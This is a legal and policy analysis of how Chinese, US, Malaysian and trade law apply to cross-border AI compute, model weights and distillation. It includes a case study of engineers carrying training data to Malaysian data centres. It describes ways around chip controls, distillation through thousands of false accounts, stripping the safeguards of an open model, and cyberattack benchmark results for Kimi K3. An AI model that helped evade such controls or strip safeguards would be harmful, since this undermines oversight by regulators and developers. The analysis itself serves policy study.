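China's Ministry of Commerce issued its own Blocking Rules in January 2021. They allow the ministry to prohibit compliance with foreign measures that unfairly restrict Chinese companies' trade with third countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*. The ministry first used this power on 2 May 2026, against American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of trading in Iranian oil, as Yilmaz (2026) reported in *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms*. The Global Times article *China issues first prohibition order to safeguard international trade order* cites the European regulation as a precedent.

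In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added Decree 835, which covers foreign "improper extraterritorial measures" more generally. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* includes an unofficial translation. Officials must consider whether a measure violates international law, whether the regulated conduct has an "appropriate connection" with the foreign state, and whether the measure harms China. Once they announce that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. Foreign companies that take part may have their assets in China frozen or lose the right to trade with Chinese firms.

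The decree also claims jurisdiction for China over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) says this is the first time such rules have made that claim expressly. China's objection to the American chip rules therefore has to be that the conduct they cover is too weakly connected with the United States.

### An operator between two laws

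Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre has rented 800 H100s to a Chinese company since before November 2026. Under the new BIS rule, the data centre needs an American licence to continue the rental after 17 February 2027. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the rule, puts the maximum civil fine at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

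If the licence does not arrive and the operator ends the contract, the operator may face claims under Chinese law. On 17 November China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry does not appear to have issued a prohibition order against the rule by early December, so the conflict was still potential. The table assumes that the ministry issues one.

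| What the operator does | Under American law | Under Chinese law, after a prohibition order |
|---|---|---|
| Continues with a licence | Lawful | Probably safe, unless China treats applying for the licence as compliance |
| Continues without a licence | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Ends the contract | Lawful | Possible damages and penalties |
| Cuts the customer to 757 H100s | Lawful if it has no other such customers and this is at most half its capacity | Possibly still unlawful, since the American rule caused the cut |

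Even without an order, the customer might sue. Article 14 of the decree lets Chinese companies claim damages from anyone who harms them by carrying out an improper foreign measure, and it does not expressly require officials to have identified the measure first. But under Article 19, any separate rules on foreign restrictions of trade with third countries take precedence over the decree. Those rules are presumably the 2021 Blocking Rules, under which such a claim depends on a prohibition order.

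The decree allows exemptions, but Article 6 mentions only Chinese citizens and organisations as applicants. A Chinese cloud company could therefore ask permission to obey the American rule, but the Malaysian operator apparently could not.

In practice, the operator's choice depends on what each government can take from it. An operator with no property or suppliers in China can probably ignore a Chinese fine more easily than the loss of American chips. But if most of its customers are Chinese, it will have little use for new chips once those customers leave. AnJie Broad advises companies to agree in their contracts on licences, suspension of service and moving the work elsewhere. Such a clause may defeat a claim for breach of contract, but it is unlikely to excuse disobeying a prohibition order.

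### Do export licences break trade law?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on trade in goods. The United States, China, Malaysia and Taiwan are all WTO members. Article XI allows members to tax exports but not to prohibit or restrict them by other means, expressly including export licences. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had breached the article by pressing its manufacturers not to sell semiconductors abroad below cost, even though the government's requests were not formally binding.

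A licence that officials can refuse is a clearer restriction than those requests. The American licence requirement for chips shipped to Malaysia therefore breaches Article XI unless an exception applies. It may also breach Article I, which requires equal treatment of all members, because the same chips can normally go to Japan without a licence.

Article XI is harder to apply once the chips have left the United States. Its wording is not expressly limited to exports from the restricting state's own territory, so Malaysia could argue that it covers American restrictions on sales from Taiwan. But when a Malaysian data centre takes on a Chinese customer, which BIS calls an in-country transfer, nothing is exported. Malaysia would have to argue that limits on a chip's later use also restrict its original sale. Article XI is also hard to apply to model weights, because WTO members have never settled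 whether a downloaded file counts as a good.

The GATT has exceptions for matters such as critical shortages and protecting health, but the United States would rely on the security exception in Article XXI. That article allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or to trade in arms or other goods to supply a military establishment, or if it is taken during "war or other emergency in international relations".

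In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russian limits on goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. Russia argued that a panel could not review a member's security decision. The panel disagreed:

- It decides for itself whether one of the three situations exists. An emergency can be an armed conflict, a latent conflict, or a serious crisis or heightened tension between states.
- The member decides what its essential security interests are, but must do so in good faith.
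- The measure must be at least plausible as a way to protect those interests. If it is, the panel leaves its necessity to the member.

Russia won, because its relations with Ukraine had been in such an emergency since 2014.

On this reading, the United States could easily justify refusing chips to a Chinese army laboratory, because the chips would supply a military establishment. To stop a Chinese online shop from renting chips, it would probably have to show an emergency. It could point to tension over Taiwan and to cyberattacks. China could answer that BIS released the rule just before Trump and Xi's third summit of the year, while a trade truce was in force until January (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). If a panel found an emergency, the United States would probably win, because a ban on renting chips is a plausible way to slow a rival's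 military use of AI.

### China's complaint at the WTO

On 12 December 2022, China began a WTO case, DS615, over the first broad American chip controls. According to *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), China relied on Articles I and XI of the GATT, among others, and on WTO agreements about investment, patents and services. USTR still listed the case as pending in January 2026, with no entry after February 2023. China does not appear to have asked for a panel.

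Russia and Taiwan asked to join the consultations. Taiwan cited its 26 per cent share of global semiconductor revenue in 2021. In its reply, USTR maintained that WTO dispute settlement cannot review national security questions. The *Russia* panel had rejected that view, but panel rulings do not bind later panels.

Even if China won before a panel, it might gain little. A losing member can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal ends. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. An appeal therefore stops the case, and without an adopted report the WTO cannot authorise China to retaliate. The United States filed such appeals in January 2023, after panels had rejected its security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

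China, unlike the United States, has joined the European Union and others in an arrangement that replaces WTO appeals with arbitration. If the Union challenged Chinese export licences for rare earths, China therefore could not stop the case by appealing. In 2014 China lost a WTO case over its limits on rare-earth exports, so it has reason to be careful about asking for a strict reading of Article XI. DS615 predates the rule on remote access, which China would probably have to challenge separately.

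### Rented computing as a service

WTO law probably treats renting out computing capacity as a service, as BIS's old advice did. The UN classification that many members used for their commitments under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) includes computer "time-sharing", an older name for paying to use someone else's machine.

The GATS offers China limited help because it has no general ban on restricting exports of services, and its main duties protect suppliers, whereas the Chinese company is a customer. Malaysia has a better claim. The GATS requires members to treat service suppliers from all other members equally, and its definition of trade includes services supplied from one member's territory into another's. Malaysia could complain that its operators need licences for chips that Japanese operators can normally receive without one, and so find it harder to serve customers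 anywhere. The United States would reply that the rule concerns chips, not services. That would not necessarily exclude the GATS, since WTO rulings have applied both the GATT and the GATS to a single measure. But the United States could also invoke the GATS security exception, which is much like the one in the GATT.

### Data-flow and source-code clauses

Some newer trade agreements come closer to protecting transfers of models. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Malaysia and Singapore, requires each member to let companies from other members send information abroad electronically for their business. Model weights are information in the ordinary sense. If Japan stopped a Singaporean company from sending weights from its Tokyo laboratory to Singapore, Japan would have to show that the ban served a legitimate public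 purpose and went no further than necessary, or invoke the agreement's security exception.

The United States is not in the CPTPP, but its agreement with Canada and Mexico (USMCA) has a similar clause. Canada could have cited that clause in June 2026, when Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to switch off two models for Canadian customers. The clause covers questions and answers sent over a network, so Canada would not have had to prove that access to a model is an export. The United States would have had a strong defence, because the USMCA allows a party to take whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security. Unlike the GATT, neither the USMCA nor the CPTPP lists the situations in which a party may do so.

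Source-code clauses in trade agreements affect governments that want to inspect a model before it enters their market. Under the CPTPP, Malaysia may not demand the source code of a Japanese company's mass-market software as a condition of its sale. The USMCA also protects algorithms, but lets regulators demand them for a specific investigation. Neither agreement mentions weights, which are not source code in the usual sense. A regulator could probably ask to test a model without breaching these clauses, but a rule that made every foreign developer hand over its training code would be much more likely to breach them.

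These clauses bind only the parties to each agreement. The United States withdrew its support for similar proposals at the WTO in 2023, and the text on electronic commerce that negotiators completed in 2024 does not include them.

### Intervention and self-determination

China's objections go beyond trade rules. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion" and accused the United States of interfering in trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). International law forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. But in *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo and cuts in aid did not break this rule. If a state may generally stop all trade with another, refusing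 to sell it one product is hardly unlawful intervention.

Malaysia could make the argument more convincingly. BIS's threat to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion is meant to change how Malaysia governs data centres on its own territory, which is normally for Malaysia to decide. But governments have long used market access to influence one another, and after *Nicaragua* Malaysia would need to show unusually severe pressure.

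Some scholars also see a conflict with self-determination, a people's right to choose its own laws and institutions, which both main UN human rights covenants recognise. They argue that a state violates this right when it imposes its own law on foreigners abroad who never accepted it, even if the state has a recognised basis for jurisdiction. The state may still apply rules that the foreign people has accepted, for instance through a treaty. On this view, the United States could act against a Malaysian company that supplied a biological weapons programme, because Malaysia has accepted the ban on such weapons, but it could not decide which Chinese online shops may rent computing power in Johor. Few governments have adopted this view, and it is hard to reconcile with how widely states already regulate abroad.

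The United States can reply that nobody has to buy American chips, and that anyone who does accepts the conditions attached. This argument is strong for new shipments, where the operator knows the conditions and can refuse, but weaker for chips the operator bought before the rule existed.

The argument also depends on buyers having a real alternative. AI projects rely so heavily on American-designed chips that a buyer who refuses American terms may have to do without an advanced data centre. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar complaint about models at the June 2026 G7 summit, warning of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", as National Law Review reported. This dependence does not make a condition unlawful, but the United States can't claim complete freedom to set its terms, because it promised in the GATT not to restrict exports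 except for specified reasons.

Krisch wants powerful states to be more accountable to the people they regulate abroad. BIS offers a little of this accountability by taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. A Malaysian operator can comment, but unlike an American company, it has no representative in Congress to take up its case.

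## How do the laws combine in a single case?

In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. They loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips, and later took home a model's parameters. Huang and Lin (2025) reported the trip for the Wall Street Journal in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. China, Malaysia and the United States could each claim authority over parts of the operation, but few of their rules applied to it in March 2025. More such rules existed by December 2026.

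### What is known about the case

The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. The engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, and returned with several hundred gigabytes of results.

The company had turned to the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who was using their chips, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Huang and Lin rely on a corporate registry document for the ownership and on people involved for the preparations. They do not name the company, the data centre or the type of chip.

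No government appears to have confirmed the story. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 18 June 2025 that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a much larger figure, 4.8 petabytes, because it treats 80 terabytes as the amount on each drive. The original wording reads more naturally as 80 terabytes in total, or about 1.3 terabytes a drive.

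Applying the law requires some assumptions that go beyond the reporting:

- The company has its headquarters in mainland China and ultimately owns the Malaysian entity.
- A Malaysian-owned firm runs the data centre and bought the chips for itself.
- Each server held eight Nvidia H100s, a common arrangement.

For December 2026, assume that the same events happen again from the start, including the delivery of the chips.

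### The data leave China

| State | Basis for its authority | Rule in March 2025 | Rule in December 2026 | Means of enforcement | Treaty duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Territory; the company's nationality | Security assessment for important data or large amounts of personal data | The same, and possibly registration of technology that travels with the data | Airport checks; penalties at home | None |
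| Malaysia | Territory, once the drives arrive | No relevant restriction reported | No relevant restriction reported | Customs checks | None |

China has the strongest claim because a Chinese company took the data out of China. Whether the company needed approval depends on what was in the files. Exporting any amount of important data requires a security assessment, while exporting a collection of product photographs might not.

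The engineers had also spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, so they presumably took the program with them. In December 2026, they might have to register the program if it appeared in China's draft technology catalogue, but that is unlikely because the draft mainly covers code for much larger models.

### The chips reach Malaysia

| State | Basis for its authority | Rule in March 2025 | Rule in December 2026 | Means of enforcement | Treaty duty to act |
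|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Origin of the chips, or of the technology used to make them; state security | Licence if the chips are for a Chinese company | Licence for any delivery to this operator | Penalties against suppliers in the United States; refusal of further chips | None |
| Malaysia | Territory | No import licence | No import licence | Customs checks; seizure if its own law allows | None |

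The American license requirement for advanced chips going to Chinese companies dates from November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement to a different section of the EAR, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters wondered whether the requirement had lapsed (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed in June 2026 that it still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

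On the assumed facts, the requirement did not cover this delivery in March 2025, because a Malaysian firm bought the chips for itself. The AI Diffusion Rule's wider licence requirement had taken effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters generally did not have to comply until 15 May, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes. By then BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

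In December 2026, the supplier needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the five countries that BIS added in November. It also needs one if it knows that the data centre will provide enough computing power to a Chinese company. The supplier will find it harder than before to claim that it didn't know, because BIS expects suppliers to ask how the data centre checks its customers.

### The company rents computing power

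| State | Basis for its authority | Rule in March 2025 | Rule in December 2026 | Means of enforcement | Treaty duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Territory | None on who may rent | None on who may rent; reporting law planned | Inspection or closure, if its own law allows | None |
| United States | Origin of the chips, or of the technology used to make them; state security | None on rentals, unless BIS's later reading of the 2023 rule is right | Licence above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Penalties; Entity List; refusal of further chips | None |
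| China | The customer's nationality | None against the rental | None against the rental; power to forbid compliance with the American rule | Action against companies and assets in China | None |

An H100 has a total processing performance of 15,832, so the rented servers have:

300 × 8 × 15,832 = 37,996,800 aggregate TPP

That is more than three times the threshold in the November rule. National Law Review calculates that 95 such servers are enough to cross it. With four H100s in each server, the total would still be above the threshold, at about 19 million. But if the "advanced Nvidia chips" were A100s, an older model with a TPP of 4,992, 300 servers with eight chips each would total 11,980,800, just below the threshold, and one more server would put the total above it. The reported figure of "about 300" is therefore not precise enough to show whether A100 servers would cross the threshold.

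The Malaysian entity would not help the company avoid the rule, which depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The directors' nationality is irrelevant. Hiring an independent Malaysian firm to train the model and hand it over would not avoid the rule either, judging by Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

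This result could change depending on what the model was for, which nobody has reported. A company with 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and videos could be building a commercial recommender system, and the rule has an exception for those.

According to the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS's advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR still stood in March 2025. BIS's later reading of the 2023 rule would cover the 300 servers only if the company used more than half of the centre's computing power. For that, the centre would need to have fewer than 600 similar servers, and its size is unknown. Even if the reading did cover the servers, the operator could argue that it had not received fair notice.

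In December 2026, the 90 days that BIS allows for existing arrangements would not help the operator, because the rental is assumed to be new.

### The weights go home

| State | Basis for its authority | Rule in March 2025 | Rule in December 2026 | Means of enforcement | Treaty duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Territory | No specific control on ordinary weights | No specific control on ordinary weights | Checks at departure, if its own law allows | None |
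| United States | At most, the American technology behind the chips | Control on very large closed models, with compliance not yet due | No specific control on weights | Very little once the weights leave the data centre | None |
| China | Territory; the company's nationality | None against bringing them home | None against bringing them home | Control over the company and its copies | None |

The November rule applies to the rental, but it does not by itself make the weights sent back a controlled item. The rule covers advanced chips, the equipment that contains them, and related software and technology. Holland & Knight explains that it also removed 4E091, the only entry for model weights on the American list.

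The old entry would not have covered these weights anyway. Its threshold was 10^26 operations, and 2,400 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed would need more than three years to reach it, but the engineers were back in China by mid-June 2025, about three months after they left.

If the company trained the model in Malaysia with its own data and code, the weights are probably not subject to the EAR. They did not come from the United States, and BIS no longer has a foreign direct product rule written for weights. BIS could therefore penalise the operator for an unlicensed rental even if no ordinary export rule requires the engineers to get a licence to take the weights home.

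China's draft catalogue doesn't apply to this leg either, because it controls technology that leaves China. If the company later wanted to license the weights abroad, the draft would apply only if the model met one of its tests. The model probably would not meet the size test of two trillion parameters, which would take up four terabytes at two bytes each, because the engineers brought back only several hundred gigabytes.

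### Changing one fact

#### The weights are stolen

Suppose the engineers break into another tenant's servers and copy an American developer's unpublished weights instead of training a model. Malaysia can prosecute them for a break-in on its territory. The amount of computing power no longer matters, since copying a file takes hardly any.

American law may not help the developer much. The weights came from the United States, so they are subject to the EAR, but taking them to China normally needs no licence because the control list has no entry for them. If the engineers did everything in Malaysia, the Economic Espionage Act would not help either, because it requires an act in the United States that furthered the theft.

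The cybercrime treaties do not oblige Malaysia or China to act. Neither country is a party to the Budapest Convention, and the UN convention that both have signed is not in force. The UN treaty on organised crime binds all three countries, but four employees who commit a single theft may not count as an organised criminal group.

#### The operator is American

If an American company runs the data centre, the United States can regulate the company as its own national, without relying on the origin of the chips. Richardson and colleagues suggest that such operators could keep records and enforce rules for their home governments. The United States could order the company to produce its customer records or stop serving the Chinese company, though this would be more complicated if the American company operated through a separate Malaysian subsidiary.

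In March 2025, this stronger claim would have made little difference, because BIS still had no clear rule against the rental. In December 2026, the exemption for American recipients can mean that the operator doesn't need the new country-based licence. But the operator still needs a licence to rent 300 H100 servers to the Chinese company because, as WilmerHale points out, the data-centre rule has no exception for American operators.

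Huang and Lin report a second deal that comes close to this example. In early 2025, a Beijing company took over a lease for 200 AI servers in Malaysia that a data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. At eight H100s per server, the servers total about 25.3 million aggregate TPP. Under the November rule, the change of tenant would trigger a licence requirement even though the servers did not move.

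Having an American operator does not make either deal an export of controlled weights. But an American company can break a separate rule on US persons if it knowingly supports certain weapons programmes or foreign military-intelligence services, whether or not the model is controlled.

#### The model is for a weapons programme

Now suppose the company is training the model to help a biological weapons programme, and Malaysia's government knows it. This is the only one of the three changes that clearly triggers a treaty duty to act. China must prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. Malaysia must have laws against helping terrorist groups obtain such weapons. If the programme belonged to a foreign government and Malaysia knowingly let the training continue, it would struggle to deny that it had assisted the programme.

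American law also becomes stricter. A supplier that knew the purpose would need a licence for even a single server subject to the EAR, in both March 2025 and December 2026, because the catch-all controls on weapons programmes have no 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

These duties depend on knowledge that is difficult to obtain. The operator can see how heavily a customer uses its servers but normally cannot tell what the model is for. If Malaysia knows only that a Chinese company has rented 300 servers, the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons do not require it to stop the work.

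### When laws add up, fill gaps or conflict

In most of this case, each law applies in addition to the others. In December 2026, the company may need Chinese approval to take the data out of China, and the operator needs an American licence to rent out the servers. Neither approval replaces the other. Malaysian copyright law also applies to any protected images and videos that the engineers copy onto the servers. If every necessary permission has to be in place before training starts, a single refusal will prevent it.

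One state's law can also fill a gap in another's. The American rule controls who rents Malaysia's chips, which Malaysia generally does not do itself. Malaysian customs officers can search containers in a Malaysian port, where American officers cannot. Anyone who applies for Malaysia's permit to send American AI chips abroad must also enclose an American reexport licence. This works less well when one government lacks information that the other may have, as when Malaysia had to ask the United States for a list of chip buyers.

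Laws conflict directly only when a person cannot obey both. In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions", Fortune reported. An operator can therefore refuse a Chinese customer to satisfy BIS without breaking any Malaysian rule. China's foreign ministry objected at the time to coercing countries into restricting their cooperation with China, but that objection does not bind the operator. If China formally prohibits compliance with the November rule, the operator may face an American penalty for continuing the rental and a Chinese one for ending it.

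### Why control matters when nobody ranks the claims

International law has no general rule for which of these states should prevail. Malaysia's authority over its territory does not cancel China's authority over a Chinese company, and neither rules out an American claim based on security, if that claim is valid. States are legally equal, so none can bind the others to its preferred ranking without their consent. They could agree on a ranking by treaty, as they did for ship collisions, but have not done so for AI.

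A court could instead compare the states' interests. Malaysia has an interest in the data centre and its revenue, China has an interest in its company, and the United States fears that the model may strengthen a rival. There is no agreed way to weigh a possible security threat against a loss of business, and no court has automatic authority over all three governments. A Malaysian or American court would start from its own country's law.

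The outcome therefore often depends on who has physical control. Chinese officers can stop the drives at the airport in Beijing. While training is under way, the data centre can disconnect the servers, and Malaysia can order it to do so if Malaysian law allows. The United States can block the operator's next shipment of chips if the operator does not cooperate. Once the engineers have brought the weights home, neither Malaysia nor the United States can retrieve them without China's help.

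The last chance to stop the weights from leaving may come before the engineers travel. If uploading 80 terabytes would take two months, uploading a 500-gigabyte file over the same connection would take about nine hours. The company could send the finished model to China overnight, so customs officers who searched the engineers' luggage the next morning might find only copies of weights that were already there.

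## Which transfers does existing law miss?

The engineers who carried their weights home from Malaysia probably needed no licence from anyone. Other transfers escape control for different reasons. A government may have authority over a transfer but no duty to use it, or it may have a suitable law but be unable to enforce it because the file, machine or company is beyond its officers' reach. These failures need different remedies, since a new offence won't help anyone find a copied file and inspectors can't stop conduct that is lawful, however many there are.

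### Models that anyone can download

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, put its model Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Between 16 and 27 July, the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks.

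*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model in this field. K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The second test was a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

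K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. But the simulated network had no active defenders. The institutes had also switched off the safeguards on the American models, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than their scores suggest.

Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. The EAR would not have prevented this even if Moonshot had been an American company. Under section 734.7, technology and software are "published", and so outside the EAR, once they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting them on an open website is enough. The catch-all controls then no longer apply either, because they cover only items subject to the EAR. The separate limits on what US persons may do for foreign weapons programmes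 still apply.

Some new custom Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. This requirement probably does not restrict dissemination if everyone may still pass on a copy, but a licence that forbade sharing would.

China's draft catalogue would treat open release as an export and offer an automatic licence for it. The registration form already in use includes a question about exports made without a contract, a category that, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to open-sourcing. An Australian analyst quoted in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says it is unclear what the promised immediate clearance will mean in practice.

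No treaty obliges China or any other state to stop the release of a general-purpose model. Enforcement also fails after release, because a court order requiring Moonshot or a hosting site to remove the official copy would not affect copies that users had already downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns, in a joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, that users can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin.

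Some control remains because large models need many chips to run. At two bytes per parameter, K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 70 H100s. Most users will therefore rent computing power to run it, and a provider can refuse a customer it knows to be a criminal. But 70 chips are less than a tenth of the number that triggers the November rule, and smaller models need far fewer.

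The argument for controlling publication grew stronger within weeks of K3's release. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards institute NIST also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open model for cyberattacks so far. Anyone can strip the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zhipu is on the US Entity List, but the listing doesn't restrict what the company gives away.

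Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied on some of them when it fought off an attack by OpenAI's models in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Woodward and Rogoyski also see open weights as a hedge for countries with no leading developer of their own. No government can withdraw K3 from a Canadian hospital that holds a copy, whereas Lutnick's letter cut off access to Fable 5 in Toronto in one evening.

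These benefits justify leaving most publication unrestricted. The case for an exception is strongest when tests before release show that a model gives attackers serious help they could not get elsewhere. Even then, a rule in one country achieves little if a developer in another soon publishes a similar model.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission.

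In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cites Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might well reach. None of these companies needed to copy model weights, so laws against theft and hacking are hard to apply.

Contract law fits best. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the distillation they detected breached their terms of service. But a contract binds only the parties to it, and some foreign developers have no contract with the model's owner. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they buy records of conversations that other customers had through legitimate accounts. If a company did open the accounts itself, Anthropic would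 have to prove who was behind the false names. It would then need a Chinese court's help to collect any damages from assets in China.

Lawyers disagree about whether distillation violates trade secret law. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks distillation as the American companies describe it is very unlikely to support a claim. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the opposite argument, that ordinary reverse engineering takes apart a product the owner has sold, whereas distillation extracts what a model has learned, which the owner chose to offer only through controlled access. The American statute partly supports both views, since it permits reverse engineering but counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. LawAI's view is more convincing for ordinary answers, which the company sells to the public, but the opposite argument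 is better when someone uses false accounts to extract reasoning steps that the company hides.

Copyright offers little protection for a model's answers, because American law generally requires a human author, as CSIS's *Protecting Our Edge* notes. Whether computer-misuse law applies depends on how the developer gained access. LawAI thinks that using false identities or getting around access limits could support a claim under the main American hacking statute, but that an ordinary breach of terms generally could not. A developer who reopens an account under another name after a ban could therefore commit a crime by asking questions that could be lawful from an honestly opened account.

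Export law does little to prevent such copying. A model's answers probably do not count as exports, and BIS has had no control specific to model weights since November. The copier's model is also a Chinese product, whether it was trained in China or on rented machines elsewhere.

#### What governments did in 2026

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A day later the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on distillation by foreign companies, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The memorandum directs federal departments to share intelligence with American developers, help them strengthen their defences and explore ways to hold foreign companies to account. The Next Web (2026) notes that it is a non-binding policy statement and that the White House announced no sanctions with it.

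The bill would go further by having the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and consider them for the Entity List and for sanctions under the president's emergency powers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to do so on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October.

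China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign as a new round of technology controls that shows American unease about China's open models. A ban on all distillation would also affect American companies. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models as early training data. NSTM-4 itself states that distillation has legitimate uses.

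Sanctions would avoid the argument over what distillation takes, because the government would not have to prove that an answer is property or an export. It could cut off the distilling company's supply of chips, which are needed to train on the answers it has collected. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* criticises NSTM-4 for not addressing this link between distillation and chip controls. The government would still have to show who opened the accounts, and a wrongly accused company would have few ways to challenge secret evidence. Meanwhile, developers rely mostly on their own defences. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of earlier conversation, which makes its models' reasoning harder to extract.

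### Computing divided among providers

The November rule counts the computing power a Chinese company gets from one data centre or from "linked" ones. The total therefore depends on how the data centres are organised, although the concern is how much computing power the company has.

Suppose a Chinese company has contracts with two unconnected providers in different countries, each below the threshold. Together the contracts exceed it, but neither provider may need a licence. Jones Day explains that "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot ignore obvious signs. But it has no right to see a competitor's customer list. BIS can tell a particular supplier that it needs a licence, but only if it finds out about the arrangement. It is also unclear whether two centres become "linked" if only the customer connects them. According to Morrison Foerster,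 the rule covers digital links, which supports counting the centres together, but it also requires them to work as a unified whole, which gives the providers a counterargument.

A company can lawfully rent 757 H100s from a single provider for a year. At 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, those chips can perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly half the estimated number used in the largest Chinese training runs.

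When training takes place in several countries, each host state has authority over the machines in its territory, but none can monitor or stop the whole training run. No treaty requires the host states to share their records, and confidentiality or privacy law may prevent them from doing so. The developer's home state has the widest claim to jurisdiction because it can regulate its own company everywhere, but it may not want to limit that company's work. Distance makes training less efficient because the chips must keep exchanging results, so developers have some reason not to split training across countries, but they can still do it.

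The EU's AI Act and China's draft catalogue use a better measure for this purpose, counting all the operations used to train a model, wherever the machines were. But the AI Act applies only if the model or its output reaches the European market, and the Chinese draft applies only if the technology leaves China. Both governments also depend heavily on developers' own figures.

### Data centres at sea and in orbit

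A data centre on a ship remains under the jurisdiction of at least one state after leaving port, unless the ship flies no flag. Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the state whose flag a ship flies has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions. Article 94 requires that state to exercise its control effectively. A coastal state has full authority within 12 nautical miles of its shore, and up to 200 nautical miles out it also has jurisdiction over artificial islands and fixed platforms used for economic purposes. A warship of any country may board a ship that flies no flag.

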